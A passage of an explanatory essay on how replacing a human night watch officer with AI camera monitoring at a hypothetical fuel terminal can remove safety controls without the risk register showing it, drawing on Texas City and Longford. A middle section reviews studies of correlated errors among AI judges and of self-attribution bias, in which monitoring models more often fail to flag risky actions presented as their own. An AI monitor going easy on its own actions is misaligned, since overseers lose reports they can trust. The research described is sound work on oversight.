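CFTC Commissioner Kristin Johnson warned in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* (2024) that assumptions about how well an outside supplier's service works can lead to gaps, and that a firm remains responsible when it relies on such a service. The terminal's equivalent of the missing check would be to list every place where fuel could escape and compare the list with what each camera shows. Someone would have to repeat this whenever the site moved a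 tank, camera or parking bay.

### Silent outages

In a silent outage, a monitor stops working and nobody notices. The software might keep analysing a frozen picture and correctly find no vapour in it, or an expired account might stop its messages from leaving the site. People notice a missing officer sooner, because drivers find an empty desk and the officer on the previous shift has nobody to hand over to. An officer who falls asleep is also a silent outage, because a sleeping officer is harder to notice than a missing one.

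How long an outage lasts depends on how often somebody tests the monitor. If the terminal tests it monthly and outages begin at random times, each will last about 15 days on average before a test reveals it. With daily tests, the average falls to about half a day.

Engineers often add a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends every few seconds or minutes, and an alarm is raised if it stops. This catches a crashed computer, but software that is analysing a frozen picture will still send its heartbeat. A staged event tests more of the system. If someone releases harmless theatrical smoke beside pump 6 and the supervisor telephones within two minutes, then the camera, the software, the network, the phone and the supervisor all worked that night.

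### Drift

Drift is a change in a monitor's performance as conditions move away from those its developers built and tested it for. The terminal might install brighter lights, store a new fuel blend or let trees grow across a camera's view. The software can also change while the site stays the same, for example when the supplier updates the model.

AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, can change how they operate as their interactions accumulate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as "runtime behavioural drift". It also describes a division of knowledge that makes any drift harder to catch. Developers know their model's limits but not how customers will use it, and customers may not know those limits. A supplier might know that its software works poorly under a certain kind of floodlight but not know that the terminal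 has bought some.

The number of alerts is a poor guide to drift. In the example with a million events, suppose that the share of dangerous events the monitor catches falls from 90% to 70%. It then misses 30 dangerous events instead of 10. But because nearly all the alerts are false, the total only drops from 10,089 to 10,069, a change of 0.2%, which is too small for a supervisor to notice. To detect drift, the terminal would have to keep testing the software on known leaks, either staged or recorded, and the recordings would need to be recent enough to include the new lights.

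### Alerts that reach nobody able to act

A monitor can detect a leak and still fail to prevent an accident. The supervisor may be driving, out of signal or on holiday, or the alert may go to someone who has left the company. Even a supervisor who answers at once may lack the authority to stop loading. The alert may also come too late for anyone to act on, as it did in Tempe.

A supplier's detection rate covers only the first step. Suppose the software catches 90% of leaks, 95% of its alerts arrive, and the supervisor answers 90% of those in time and correctly judges 90% of the ones they answer. The response team then gets a call for about 69% of leaks (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). These figures are invented, but they show why adding a second person to the on-call list might help more than buying a monitor that catches 95% of leaks.

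### When two monitors miss the same event

A second monitor can catch some of what the first misses, but it helps much less if both tend to miss the same events. When two controls fail together for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. For example, a power cut can disable every camera at once.

For two monitors that miss a share p₁ and a share p₂ of dangerous events, the share that both miss is:

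P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term, p₁p₂, is the share of events that both monitors would miss if their misses were unrelated. The second term adds the shared misses that come from correlation. The correlation ρ is 0 when a miss by one monitor does not change the chance that the other misses too. For two monitors with equal miss rates, it is 1 when they always miss the same events. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two monitors' misses, and multiplying ρ by it converts the correlation into a share of events.

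The following figures are illustrative. In the second row, the organisation has replaced the person with another tool.

| Pair of monitors | Miss rates | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and tool | 20% and 10% | 0 | 2.0% |
| Two tools | 10% and 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Two tools | 10% and 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Person and tool | 20% and 10% | 0.3 | 5.6% |

The new tool misses half as many events as the person did, but the pair of monitors now misses 55 dangerous events in 1,000, up from 20. A manager who compared only the new tool with the person would approve the change, because the increase in missed events appears only when somebody measures the pair together.

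The result depends heavily on the correlation between the two tools' misses. The change would be an improvement if those misses were unrelated, and it would break even at a correlation of about 0.11. The result also depends on the person, who adds much less if they often struggle with the same events as the tool, as the last row shows. A complacent person who missed more than 55% of events would add less than the second tool, even if the person's misses were unrelated to the first tool's.

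### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies make different errors. They used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. In the second, which covered 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

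Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Monitors bought from two different suppliers may therefore still make many of the same errors.

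These percentages can't be used directly as ρ in the formula, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while ρ measures how strongly errors by one model correlate with errors by the other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured ρ in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They used language models as judges of other models' output and asked them to pick the better of two responses where the right choice was already known.

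Three of the judges were leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). On one test set they averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. On a second set the correlation was 0.60. The illustrative correlation of 0.5 is therefore realistic for a pair of leading models on this kind of task, but it would be too high for the main group of ten judges, which were built from five smaller models that anyone can download and whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21.

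When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the smaller models' results as a guide, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on the first set and fell only slightly on the second. The correlation therefore seems to have little to do with some questions being hard for all models, but they did not identify the cause.

Pairing a strong model with a weak one made their errors more independent. The correlation between the errors of a leading judge and a smaller one was only 0.07, compared with an average of 0.44 among the study's six leading judges. Those six were wrong on 11% of questions on average, so by the formula two of them would both be wrong on about 5.5%. A leading judge and the smaller one, which is wrong 34% of the time, would both be wrong on about 4.8%. The difference is small and the calculation uses averages, but it suggests that a much worse second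 monitor can be at least as useful as a better one. However, the two monitors would disagree much more often, and somebody would have to settle those disagreements.

Larger panels do not solve the problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

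By the same measure, Kohli's figures for human panels on this and two similar tests ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 votes. People also share errors, but apparently fewer. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

These studies give a manager good reason to doubt that two AI monitors are independent until someone has tested them on the same events and counted the ones both missed. However, none of the studies tested software that looks for vapour in camera footage, and none measured how much a person's errors overlap with an AI model's.

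### AI judges that favour their own work

An AI model that checks another AI model's output may favour that output, because the two may be related models or even the same model. Software that detects vapour doesn't carry this risk because it has no work of its own to favour.

Correlated errors alone can make such a judge too generous, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly reports that, across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Preventing a model from judging its own output is therefore not enough if a closely related model judges it instead.

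*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favour their own output. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not appear biased just because it wrote good answers. All eight favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions closer to first than the other models did. Telling the models who wrote each answer made the effect slightly weaker.

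In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen (2026) argue that much of the reported bias comes from how people measure it. They point out that a judge faced with a hard question may pick its own wrong answer by chance, which looks like favouritism. When they reproduced four well-known studies, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias on average. But chance does not easily explain Ansari's result, because random ranking would push strong models' own answers down as well as weak models' answers up, and all eight judges erred in their own favour.

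Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored these choices without knowing which model had made them. The researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the choices, giving at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to two neighbouring scores. After this, the remaining models no longer favoured their own choices. This result and Ansari's could both be right if judges favour text that reads like their own writing, rather than decisions like their own.

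Chae and colleagues then added labels, some false. The same choices scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model". Hiding the author's name from a judge is therefore a sensible precaution, but Ansari's results suggest that it won't remove the bias.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for safety monitoring. It tests models that check whether actions are risky or code is correct. The models more often failed to report a bad action when it appeared as their own previous turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Stating that the action came from the same model did not produce this effect on its own, unlike in the story experiment.

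Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of prepared examples, presented as somebody else's work. Khullar and colleagues warn that a monitor can do well on those and then miss more when it reviews its own actions in use. An organisation that plans to let a model check itself, as some AI laboratories do, should therefore test it on actions it has just taken, in the same conversation. It could also run the check in a new conversation, where the models in the study reported more of the risky actions.

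## How the risk drops out of a risk register

Somebody at the terminal probably knows that a camera can freeze, that fog looks like vapour and that the watch officer checks on the technician. The board will learn of these things only if they reach the risk register. For that to happen, something has to trigger an assessment, and staff then have to identify the risk, describe it, score it, link it to controls, assign it an owner and set a review date. They could follow this procedure honestly and still lose the risk at any step.

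### Before anyone opens the register

An assessment starts when someone recognises a change that needs one. The terminal's personnel manager sees two and a half fewer salaries to pay, and the IT manager sees new software on an existing camera network. Each fills in the form for the change they see, and neither form is likely to include a question about fuel vapour.

Filing the plan as a project may not help much. UK Government guidance on project delivery gives examples of what can go wrong: undelivered benefits, unexpected social costs, outputs that become unachievable, and overruns in cost and time. The guidance also includes advice never to stop looking for risks, so a good team could look further. But most of these examples are ways for a project to fail, and the technician is in more danger if this one succeeds, because the officer leaves once the software is in place.

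The project team may also keep its own list of risks. The UK Government toolkit for AI risks includes a workbook for this, though a team may use an existing register instead. A team that starts a new workbook has little reason to open the site's register, where row T-07 still lists the officer as a control.

The organisation then holds a workshop to identify risks. The toolkit defines a risk as a "potential future event" that affects the organisation's objectives, so the facilitator asks what could happen. People suggest that the software might miss a leak, a hacker might get into the camera feeds, or the supplier might go out of business. The end of the checks on the technician doesn't fit easily into this list, because it is certain to happen on a known date and will have no consequences on most nights. The danger is that she could lie injured until morning, but that danger existed before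 the software, so people at a meeting about AI may not see it as their concern.

Who assesses the risks also matters. The UK Government recommends a team with a wide range of expertise, including people who know the business and people who will use the system. At the terminal, the supervisor who will receive the alerts is the software's user. The watch officer knows the job best but will never use the software. The officer also has an obvious interest in the outcome, so managers may not invite the officer or may discount what the officer says.

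Some organisations now automate part of this step. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, a UK government tool, uses a language model to draft fraud risk assessments from guides the authority's experts selected and documents the user supplies. A similar tool for safety could save time and might include risks the team had forgotten. But it would depend on written documents, and the terminal may have none that mention the checks on the technician.

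### "Monitoring in place"

Suppose somebody does open row T-07 when the software takes over. The controls column lists the night watch officer, who has left, so the editor replaces that entry with "night monitoring in place". The entry is literally true again, but it hides the loss of everything the officer did besides watching.

*Organizing risk* (2020), a general work on management theory, describes "risk translation", in which people can transform the meaning of a risk, and considers the political consequences. The idea fits the terminal well. The register shows no increase in risk, so nobody has to approve one.

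The risk's description, "fuel vapour escapes at night, nobody notices, and it ignites", has a similar weakness. It leaves out accidents that somebody notices but cannot prevent, such as when the supervisor sees the alert at home but cannot stop the drivers loading.

The AI monitor will probably appear in the project's workbook, but only as a mitigation. A typical entry would list "tired staff miss leaks" as the risk and the AI monitor as the mitigation. The workbook then shows how the monitor lowers a risk but not how it can fail. The UK Government's *Responding to and mitigating security risks* warns that some risk always remains after treatment, along with "a reliance on controls being correctly implemented and maintained".

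The residual score stays at 4 because the row's controls look complete. When people do rescore a risk, they often want to support an argument. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, notes that organisations use such scores to justify proposals and to show that a control is effective. Managers who want the software therefore have a reason to score what it adds, but it is less clear who is responsible for scoring what is lost when the officer leaves.

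The register is organized by risk, so a reader can look up the controls for a risk but can't easily find every risk that depends on a given control. A search for "watch officer" would find T-07 but miss a row that describes the role as "night cover" or "site staff". It would also miss any duty the register doesn't list.

### An owner who has left and a review that comes too late

If the terminal's risk register has a row for lone workers, its control owner may well be the watch officer. Once the terminal removes that post, reminders about the row go to a mailbox that nobody reads. Somebody tidying the register might enter the operations manager's name instead. That fills the column, but the operations manager is at home at three in the morning and may not know that the control requires checking on anyone.

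Row T-07 is due for review on 1 March. If the software takes over on 10 January, the terminal will operate for 50 nights with a risk score based on the officer being there. Fifty nights without a fire would be almost no evidence that the risk had stayed the same, though the reviewers may find it reassuring. If the change had raised the chance of a fire from 2.4% to 9% a year, the chance of 50 nights without one would have fallen only from 99.7% to 98.7%.

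An organisation can also tie reviews to events instead of dates. The UK Government suggests, for example, reassessing risks when developers update the underlying model or after the early releases known as Alpha and Beta. Its general advice to keep checking that treatments still work could cover a change of staff, but its examples mostly concern the software.

### The corrected rows

To rescore T-07, the terminal has to estimate how often each arrangement would fail. The figures here are invented. Without controls, there is a 30% chance in any year that vapour escapes at night and ignites. With the officer, the gas alarms miss 20% of leaks, the officer misses 40% of those, and the officer acts in time on all the others. Both therefore miss 8% of leaks, so the chance of a fire is 2.4% a year, which scores 1.

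With the software, on the earlier figures, the response team gets a timely call for about 69% of leaks. The chance of a leak without a timely call (the other 31%) is about 9% a year, which scores 2. Nobody on site can stop the loading or call for help early, so the impact score also goes back up from 4 to 5.

| Column | T-07 after the careless edit | T-07 corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Fuel vapour escapes at night, nobody notices, and it ignites | Fuel vapour escapes at night and ignites before anyone acts effectively |
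| Inherent score | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Controls | Gas alarms; night monitoring in place; response team | Gas alarms and cameras, through the software; on-call supervisor; response team, if the supervisor calls it |
| Control owner | Operations manager | Site engineer for the equipment; operations manager for the on-call rota |
| Residual score | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Treatment | Accept the remaining risk | Add a second person on call; give both authority to stop loading |
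| Test | None | Monthly smoke release at night, timed until the response team gets a call |
| Risk owner | Terminal manager | Terminal manager, with the score checked by the safety department |
| Next review | 1 March | Before the officer leaves, on 1 March, and after any change to the rota, software or site |

The corrected score doesn't mean the terminal must keep the officer. If the two treatments raised the share of leaks that get a timely call to 84%, the chance of a fire would fall to 4.8% a year and the likelihood score to 1. A fire would still be twice as likely as it was with the officer, and the managers would have to decide whether to accept that.

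The change also calls for four new rows. Their scores assume that the terminal has not yet added the new controls.

| New row | Risk | Score | New control | Owner | Test | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-31: monitor outage | The monitor stops working at night, nobody knows, and a leak ignites | 1 × 5 = 5 | Alarm for a lost signal or frozen picture | Site engineer | Staged smoke at a randomly chosen camera | A long outage or a software update |
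| T-32: coverage gap | Vapour escapes where no camera or gas detector can pick it up, and ignites | 1 × 5 = 5 | Extra detectors | Site engineer | Comparison of every possible leak point with the areas covered | Someone moves a tank, camera or parking bay |
| T-33: no manual fallback | Staff know that the monitor is down, but nobody trained can take over, and a leak ignites | 1 × 5 = 5 | Standby rota; loading stops if nobody can come | Operations manager | Quarterly night drill with the software off | A trained person leaves or goes six months without practice |
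| T-34: lone workers unchecked | A technician is injured at night and nobody finds her until morning | 2 × 4 = 8 | Device that raises an alarm when the wearer stops moving | Maintenance manager | The technician lies still, and someone times the response | New night work, or work where the device has no signal |

Some risk managers would list an outage or a coverage gap as a cause of the fire in T-07 instead of giving it its own row, which is reasonable. Separate rows make it easier to give each cause an owner and a test, but they overlap with T-07, so adding up the scores would count the same risk twice.

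### What the scores hide

Three of the four new rows score 5, so the scores don't help the managers decide which of those three to tackle first. The terminal's 5×5 scale is a risk matrix, a grid that turns ratings for likelihood and impact into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that organisations used these grids in areas ranging from highway construction to terrorism, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improved decisions.

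Cox also studied the mathematics of risk matrices. According to a summary by Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, Cox found that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards. It can also give the same rating to very different risks.

In row T-31, for example, suppose the monitor has two silent outages a year. With a monthly test, each lasts 15 days on average, so the monitor is down for 30 nights, or about 8% of the year. The gas alarms go through the same software, so on those nights the terminal has no working controls. Multiplying 8% by the 30% chance of a fire without controls gives about a 2.5% chance of a fire each year. A daily test would shorten each outage to about half a day and cut that chance thirtyfold, to about 0.08%, but the row scores 5 either way. A manager looking for savings might conclude from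 the register that daily tests achieve nothing.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order, an error called risk inversion. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates it with Cox's example of two hazards involving leaking fuel. The UK Government's scales for likelihood and financial loss allow the same error. A 19% chance of losing £900,000 scores 2 × 4 = 8, while a 21% chance of losing £60,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9. The expected loss (probability times loss) is £171,000 for the first risk and £12,600 for the second, so the risk with the lower score is more than 13 times as large.

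Cox showed that a risk matrix's ranking agrees with the underlying numerical ranking only under certain conditions, though many people believe that the matrix reflects the numerical ranking. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the result.

Talbot agrees with most of the critics' points but still defends the matrix. It can help people set priorities consistently, keep a workshop on track and present complex information briefly. He also argues that studying a matrix without the information people put into it does not show how it performs in practice. That is fair, and a good workshop might get useful results from a crude scale. The managers could fix much of the crudeness by writing even a rough percentage estimate next to each score. But at the terminal the information is also wrong, because the score of 4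 depends on an officer who has left.

### The comfort of an audit trail

Better arithmetic doesn't help if nobody has listed the control. *The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) makes a more basic criticism of enterprise risk management. Power, an accounting professor writing about the financial crisis, argued that it follows the "logic of the audit trail" and preserves boundaries within and between organisations, when it should challenge them and address how risks are connected. He wrote that the security it provides is limited at best and, at worst, "illusory".

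Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012) explains the argument in more detail. Enterprise risk management works rather like a thermostat, correcting risks that exceed set limits. Power thought this encourages people to produce ever more detailed controls and documents. The work is heavy, but he called it "cognitively comfortable", because people can feel they are following accepted principles. Imagining what else might go wrong is less comfortable, and the paperwork leaves little time for it.

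If managers judge controls by their paperwork, the software will look better than the officer. It can produce a log of every alert and a monthly report on its uptime, while the officer's conversation with the technician may leave no record. The officer also connected risks that the register lists in separate rows. When the gas alarm sounded, the officer knew that somebody was working at the far pump and had to be warned.

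Power saw a better model in business continuity management, which is planning how to keep an organisation running through a disaster. It brings together specialists from different fields to work out how their parts of the organisation depend on one another. At the terminal, the response team, the maintenance staff and the officer could talk through a night when the software is down. They would probably soon discover that nobody was free to take over the watch.

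Power's paper is an essay, so it offers possible reasons why registers omit risks but doesn't measure how often they do. In *Artefacts of risk management*, Power also describes staff who use these documents skilfully, sometimes resisting the pressure to make everything auditable and sometimes giving in to it. An experienced safety adviser might add a row for the technician regardless of the template.

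### What published lists of AI risks include

A team can also look for missing risks in published lists. One of the most extensive is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

None of the 24 subdomain descriptions covers a safeguard that disappears because an organisation has removed the person who provided it. The two closest are "overreliance and unsafe use", which is about people who trust or depend on AI too much, and "loss of human agency and autonomy", which is about people who delegate important decisions to it. The longer description of the second mentions organisations that hand control to AI to stay competitive or reduce costs, which fits the terminal. But the harms it describes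 are widespread job losses and a growing sense of helplessness, which could affect the officer. It doesn't cover the danger to the technician.

Over-reliance, such as a supervisor believing the software too readily, is a different problem from a missing control. The technician is missing a control. She doesn't rely on the software at all, and she would be just as alone if everybody distrusted it.

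One of the 1,725 entries might come closer to describing this risk, but a team that works from the subdomains would not see it. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and write that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. The terminal could document how it addresses all 24 without mentioning the technician. The repository is still much broader than a typical framework, which covers only eight of the 24. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes sector-specific lists and does not record likelihood, severity or interactions between risks.

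The UK Government toolkit is more helpful. One of its questions is which risk controls an organisation already has and how AI risk management connects to them. A team could answer by naming a committee, but a team that went through the site register row by row would find the officer. The toolkit also includes backup systems and procedures for bypassing the AI, as treatments for poor performance or the failure of a supplier's component. It lists job losses as an impact on staff, measured by the percentage reduction in the workforce, but has no entry for the safety controls lost with those jobs.

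Aona AI's commercial template comes with 30 common AI risks in eight categories, including data leakage, intellectual property and model behaviour. A removed safety role would fit most naturally in the "people and process" category. Starting with 30 risks is easier than starting with a blank page, but it may also make a team feel that it has nearly finished.

The Government Communications guide to hidden AI risks comes closest to recording this risk, because it has a category for removing people from roles. The UK Government's *A human centred approach to scaling and de risking AI tools* also includes a Hidden Risks Register. Mondaq's *UK Cabinet Office publishes new AI guidance and toolkits*, a legal briefing, says these hidden risks range from overreliance to "erosion of human oversight". The terminal would lose its officer in a single day, whereas "erosion" suggests a gradual loss while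 people stay in their jobs.

### Does the risk have to be in the register?

A risk manager could reply that a register is a summary for people who cannot read everything, so much of this detail, such as the frozen camera, does not belong in it. The terminal could instead cover the camera in the management-of-change record for replacing the officer, or in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or site is safe enough to operate.

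The reply is sound if that document exists, covers the officer's whole job and has an owner who keeps it current. Row T-07 should also refer to the document and take its score from it, so that a director who wonders why it is 10 can find the outage tests and the coverage survey. Rows T-31 to T-33 could then move into the safety case. T-34 probably could not, because an injured technician is a different accident from a fire, and T-07 would not summarise it.

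The reply is much weaker if the managers filed the plan as a staffing change, because there may then be no management-of-change record. It also fails if the safety case covers only the software. Slattery and colleagues recommend structuring safety cases with their taxonomies, but a case based only on the 24 subdomains could leave out the technician too.

Each row in the register needs to be accurate, even when the safety case is good. A summary can reasonably leave out how often the cameras freeze. But if it still gives a residual score of 4 in February, a director who relies on it will accept a likelihood of fire nearly four times the one the score was based on.

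## What inquiries and audits have found in practice

The fuel terminal is hypothetical, so its missing rows do not show what real organisations write down. Accident investigators and government auditors can provide some evidence of this, because they can obtain the documents managers wrote before a change and compare them with what happened later. Their findings are mixed. One company never assessed the loss of a safety role, while another recorded the danger twice but did not remove it.

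### Two control-room jobs become one at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting part of the ISOM unit had put far too much flammable liquid into a distillation tower. The liquid overflowed, formed a vapour cloud and caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traced the staffing of the control room back more than a decade.

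A board operator runs a process from a control room by watching screens and adjusting the controls. Two board operators had covered the ISOM and another unit. In 1999, BP cut fixed costs by nearly 25% and merged the two posts into one. Two years later, the refinery built a third unit and assigned it to the same operator.

BP itself estimated that running all three units took one operator about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when conditions were steady. A startup needs much more manual control. The Board cited a study in which the workload more than doubled when a process was upset. If the startup had doubled only a third of this operator's normal work, the operator would have had 14 hours of work in a 12-hour shift.

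The refinery had assessed both changes under its management-of-change procedure, and the assessors saw the problem both times. In 1999 they recommended a second, dedicated board operator to help with "critical transitions" during planned startups and shutdowns, but did not define the term. In 2001 they called for two board operators during any planned startup or shutdown, including those of the new unit.

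Managers did not do this for the part of the ISOM that exploded. The startup procedure provided for a second operator only during certain activities, such as when another unit was starting at the same time. The 2001 assessors had also asked managers to consider requiring a supervisor on shift for startups and shutdowns, with a target date of 21 December 2001. That item was still open when the Board published its report more than five years later.

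The assessors at Texas City identified the right risk and proposed a specific control for it, so the previous section's explanation, that the risk never reaches the paperwork, doesn't fit that case. The equivalent at the terminal would be a corrected row T-07 that lists a second person on call as the treatment, when nobody has ever put a second person on the rota.

Others raised the same concern. In a 1996 staffing review by Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, staff worried that they could not manage upsets with minimum staffing. In November 2004, a supervisor with ISOM experience emailed managers that the three units needed two board operators to run safely, particularly during upsets. In January 2005, BP learned from a safety culture survey that production staff saw understaffing as a major cause of accidents at the site.

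The refinery also had a list of key risks for 2005, and the Board quotes one of them as "Texas City kills someone". This was accurate but too general to help a manager decide anything about the control room. An entry like this describes the harm but not the missing control, so nobody can tell from it what to restore.

BP's auditors had already reported in 2003 that the practice of identifying risks and planning how to reduce them was not evident across the refinery. A year later, company assessors found no formal system for identifying high-level risks. Consultants also described a "check the box" habit, in which staff forgot about an item once they had ticked it off. Overfilling the tower had been recorded as not a credible scenario. A manager who trusted that assessment would have had little reason to pay for an extra operator to help prevent it.

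On the morning of the explosion, several people who might have helped the board operator were busy elsewhere. The day supervisor left for a family emergency, and nobody with ISOM experience took over. The lead operator had worked at the control board before but was organising contractors and training two new operators. Two technicians who knew the unit were on temporary, better-paid assignments in another part of the refinery.

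A second board operator might not have prevented the explosion. About 16 minutes before it, the level indicator showed roughly 8 feet of liquid in the tower, when the true level was 158 feet. A second operator would have seen the same false reading. A backup alarm had failed to sound, and the sight glass, used to check the level by eye, was too dirty to read. Operators had also grown used to high levels, because the liquid had risen above the indicator's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years.

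A second operator would still have had time to look for other signs. The control system showed the flow into the unit and the flow out on separate screens and did not calculate the difference, but someone who compared the two could have worked out that liquid was entering the tower and not leaving. The Board seems right to treat understaffing as one of several causes, alongside fatigue, poor training, faulty instruments and a badly designed display.

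### Esso moves its engineers to Melbourne

At Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, Esso moved the people in a safety role off site without assessing the risk. On 25 September 1998, a steel vessel in the company's oldest gas plant there broke open. The escaping vapour ignited, killing two employees and injuring eight. The accident also interrupted gas supplies across the state. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in June 1999, and the coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, draw heavily on its work.

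Until the early 1990s, Esso's engineers worked at the plant every day. Part of their job was surveillance, checking that the process stayed within safe limits. In 1992 Esso moved them to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away. It also gave operators more responsibility for running the plant and no longer expected supervisors to be there continuously. The number of supervisors and associated staff fell from 25 in 1993 to 17 in 1998.

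Esso kept some surveillance by installing a system that sent plant data to Melbourne, so that engineers could follow the process remotely. But the system carried data only from the plant's computerised controls, which recorded about 30% of the instruments in the part of the plant that failed, so the remote monitor had a coverage gap of about 70% there. Most of the other readings went onto paper charts, which operators threw away after use.

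The Longford accident began when pumps stopped and warm oil no longer flowed through the vessel. Over about four hours the vessel cooled from its normal temperature of about 100°C to perhaps minus 48°C, which made its steel brittle. Workers then restarted the flow of warm oil to fix a nearby leak, and the sudden heat cracked the vessel. The people around the leak had more than 200 years of experience at the plant between them, but none of them recognised the danger. The judge who later sentenced Esso for safety offences found that only one man had recognised it, a maintenance fitter who had learned about the hazard in the navy and left when he saw the ice.

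Esso carried out no risk assessment before it moved the engineers, although its safety management system included risk assessment and management of change among its 11 elements. Experts regarded the system as world class. The Royal Commission considered that the company's own procedure required a risk assessment both for that move and for the change to the supervisors' jobs.

Other assessments missed the danger as well:

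- In 1994, Esso reviewed the plant's risks but concentrated on equipment failure and operator error, and examined no scenario involving low temperatures.
- It planned a more detailed hazard study of the plant for 1995 and budgeted for it every year until 1998, but never carried it out.
- In March and April 1998, about six months before the accident, an external team assessed Esso's management system and concluded that the company had applied it successfully.

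The Commission found that the engineers' absence left the plant's staff without expert knowledge, including what cold could do to the vessels. Engineers could still telephone or visit, but the Commission was particularly concerned that they no longer talked informally with operators every day, because it thought people often pass on vital information that way. An assessor working from the engineers' job descriptions would have found surveillance and projects, but probably not these conversations.

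Esso disputed that the move mattered. One of its managers told the Commission that the data link gave engineers current and past readings, and that the plant manager was an engineer. But the plant manager was at another site that day, taking part in a presentation on work safety.

The Commission was more confident about some of these failures than others. It found it "inconceivable" that the missing hazard study would not have revealed factors behind the accident. On the change in supervision, it said only that an assessment "may have exposed" weaknesses in operators' training and knowledge, and it had difficulty linking the change to the failure. It found that Esso's maintenance practices did not contribute to the accident, although critics had attacked both those practices and a cut in maintenance staff from 67 to 58. The Commission did not blame every staff reduction, which makes its criticism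 of the engineers' move more credible.

### A merger that an assessment stopped

A British chemical plant considered a change much like the one at Texas City and decided against it. Braben and Morris (2019), in *Organisational Change*, describe how Cristal, a white pigment manufacturer, assessed changes to people's jobs at its Stallingborough site, which had about 330 employees. Braben and Morris both worked there when the project began.

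Managers proposed combining two operating posts because automation and process changes had altered the work over time. They consulted the affected operators and employee representatives, who supported the idea. An assessment then noted that both posts included safety-critical tasks, such as starting up and shutting down equipment and responding to hazardous events. It called for a specialist review of how one person would do all of them.

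The reviewers confirmed that one person could manage while the plant was running steadily. They also found that in some situations that person would need to be in two areas at once, and in others the response to a hazardous condition would be late. The site judged the risk unacceptable and kept both posts.

Cristal's assessors and those at Texas City both concluded that one person could cope with normal running but might not cope with anything else. Cristal required staff to complete some of the actions from an assessment, including the specialist review, before a change, and let the rest wait until afterwards. At Texas City, BP merged its posts and left the recommendation for later.

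The people doing the job supported the change and did not see the danger either. They knew the work better than anyone, but the danger arose when two tasks coincided, which may happen too rarely for anyone to remember it. The terminal's managers should ask the watch officer what the job involves, and also work through what would happen on a night when vapour escapes at pump 6 while the technician is lying injured at the far end of the site.

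Cristal introduced its first procedure for assessing organisational changes in 2007 and revised it in 2012 and 2015. The 2015 version dropped the checklist and relied on each manager's experience. According to Braben and Morris, staff completed the paperwork after the change, if at all. Many thought it was for practical matters, such as making sure a new employee got a laptop. When the site launched a new version in September 2017, it had to assess several recent changes that had not gone through the procedure.

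The account comes from people who helped design the new procedure. It gives one successful example without much detail, and nobody can show that it prevented an accident. But its writers openly report a decade of poor results, and a company kept two posts that it had nothing to gain from keeping.

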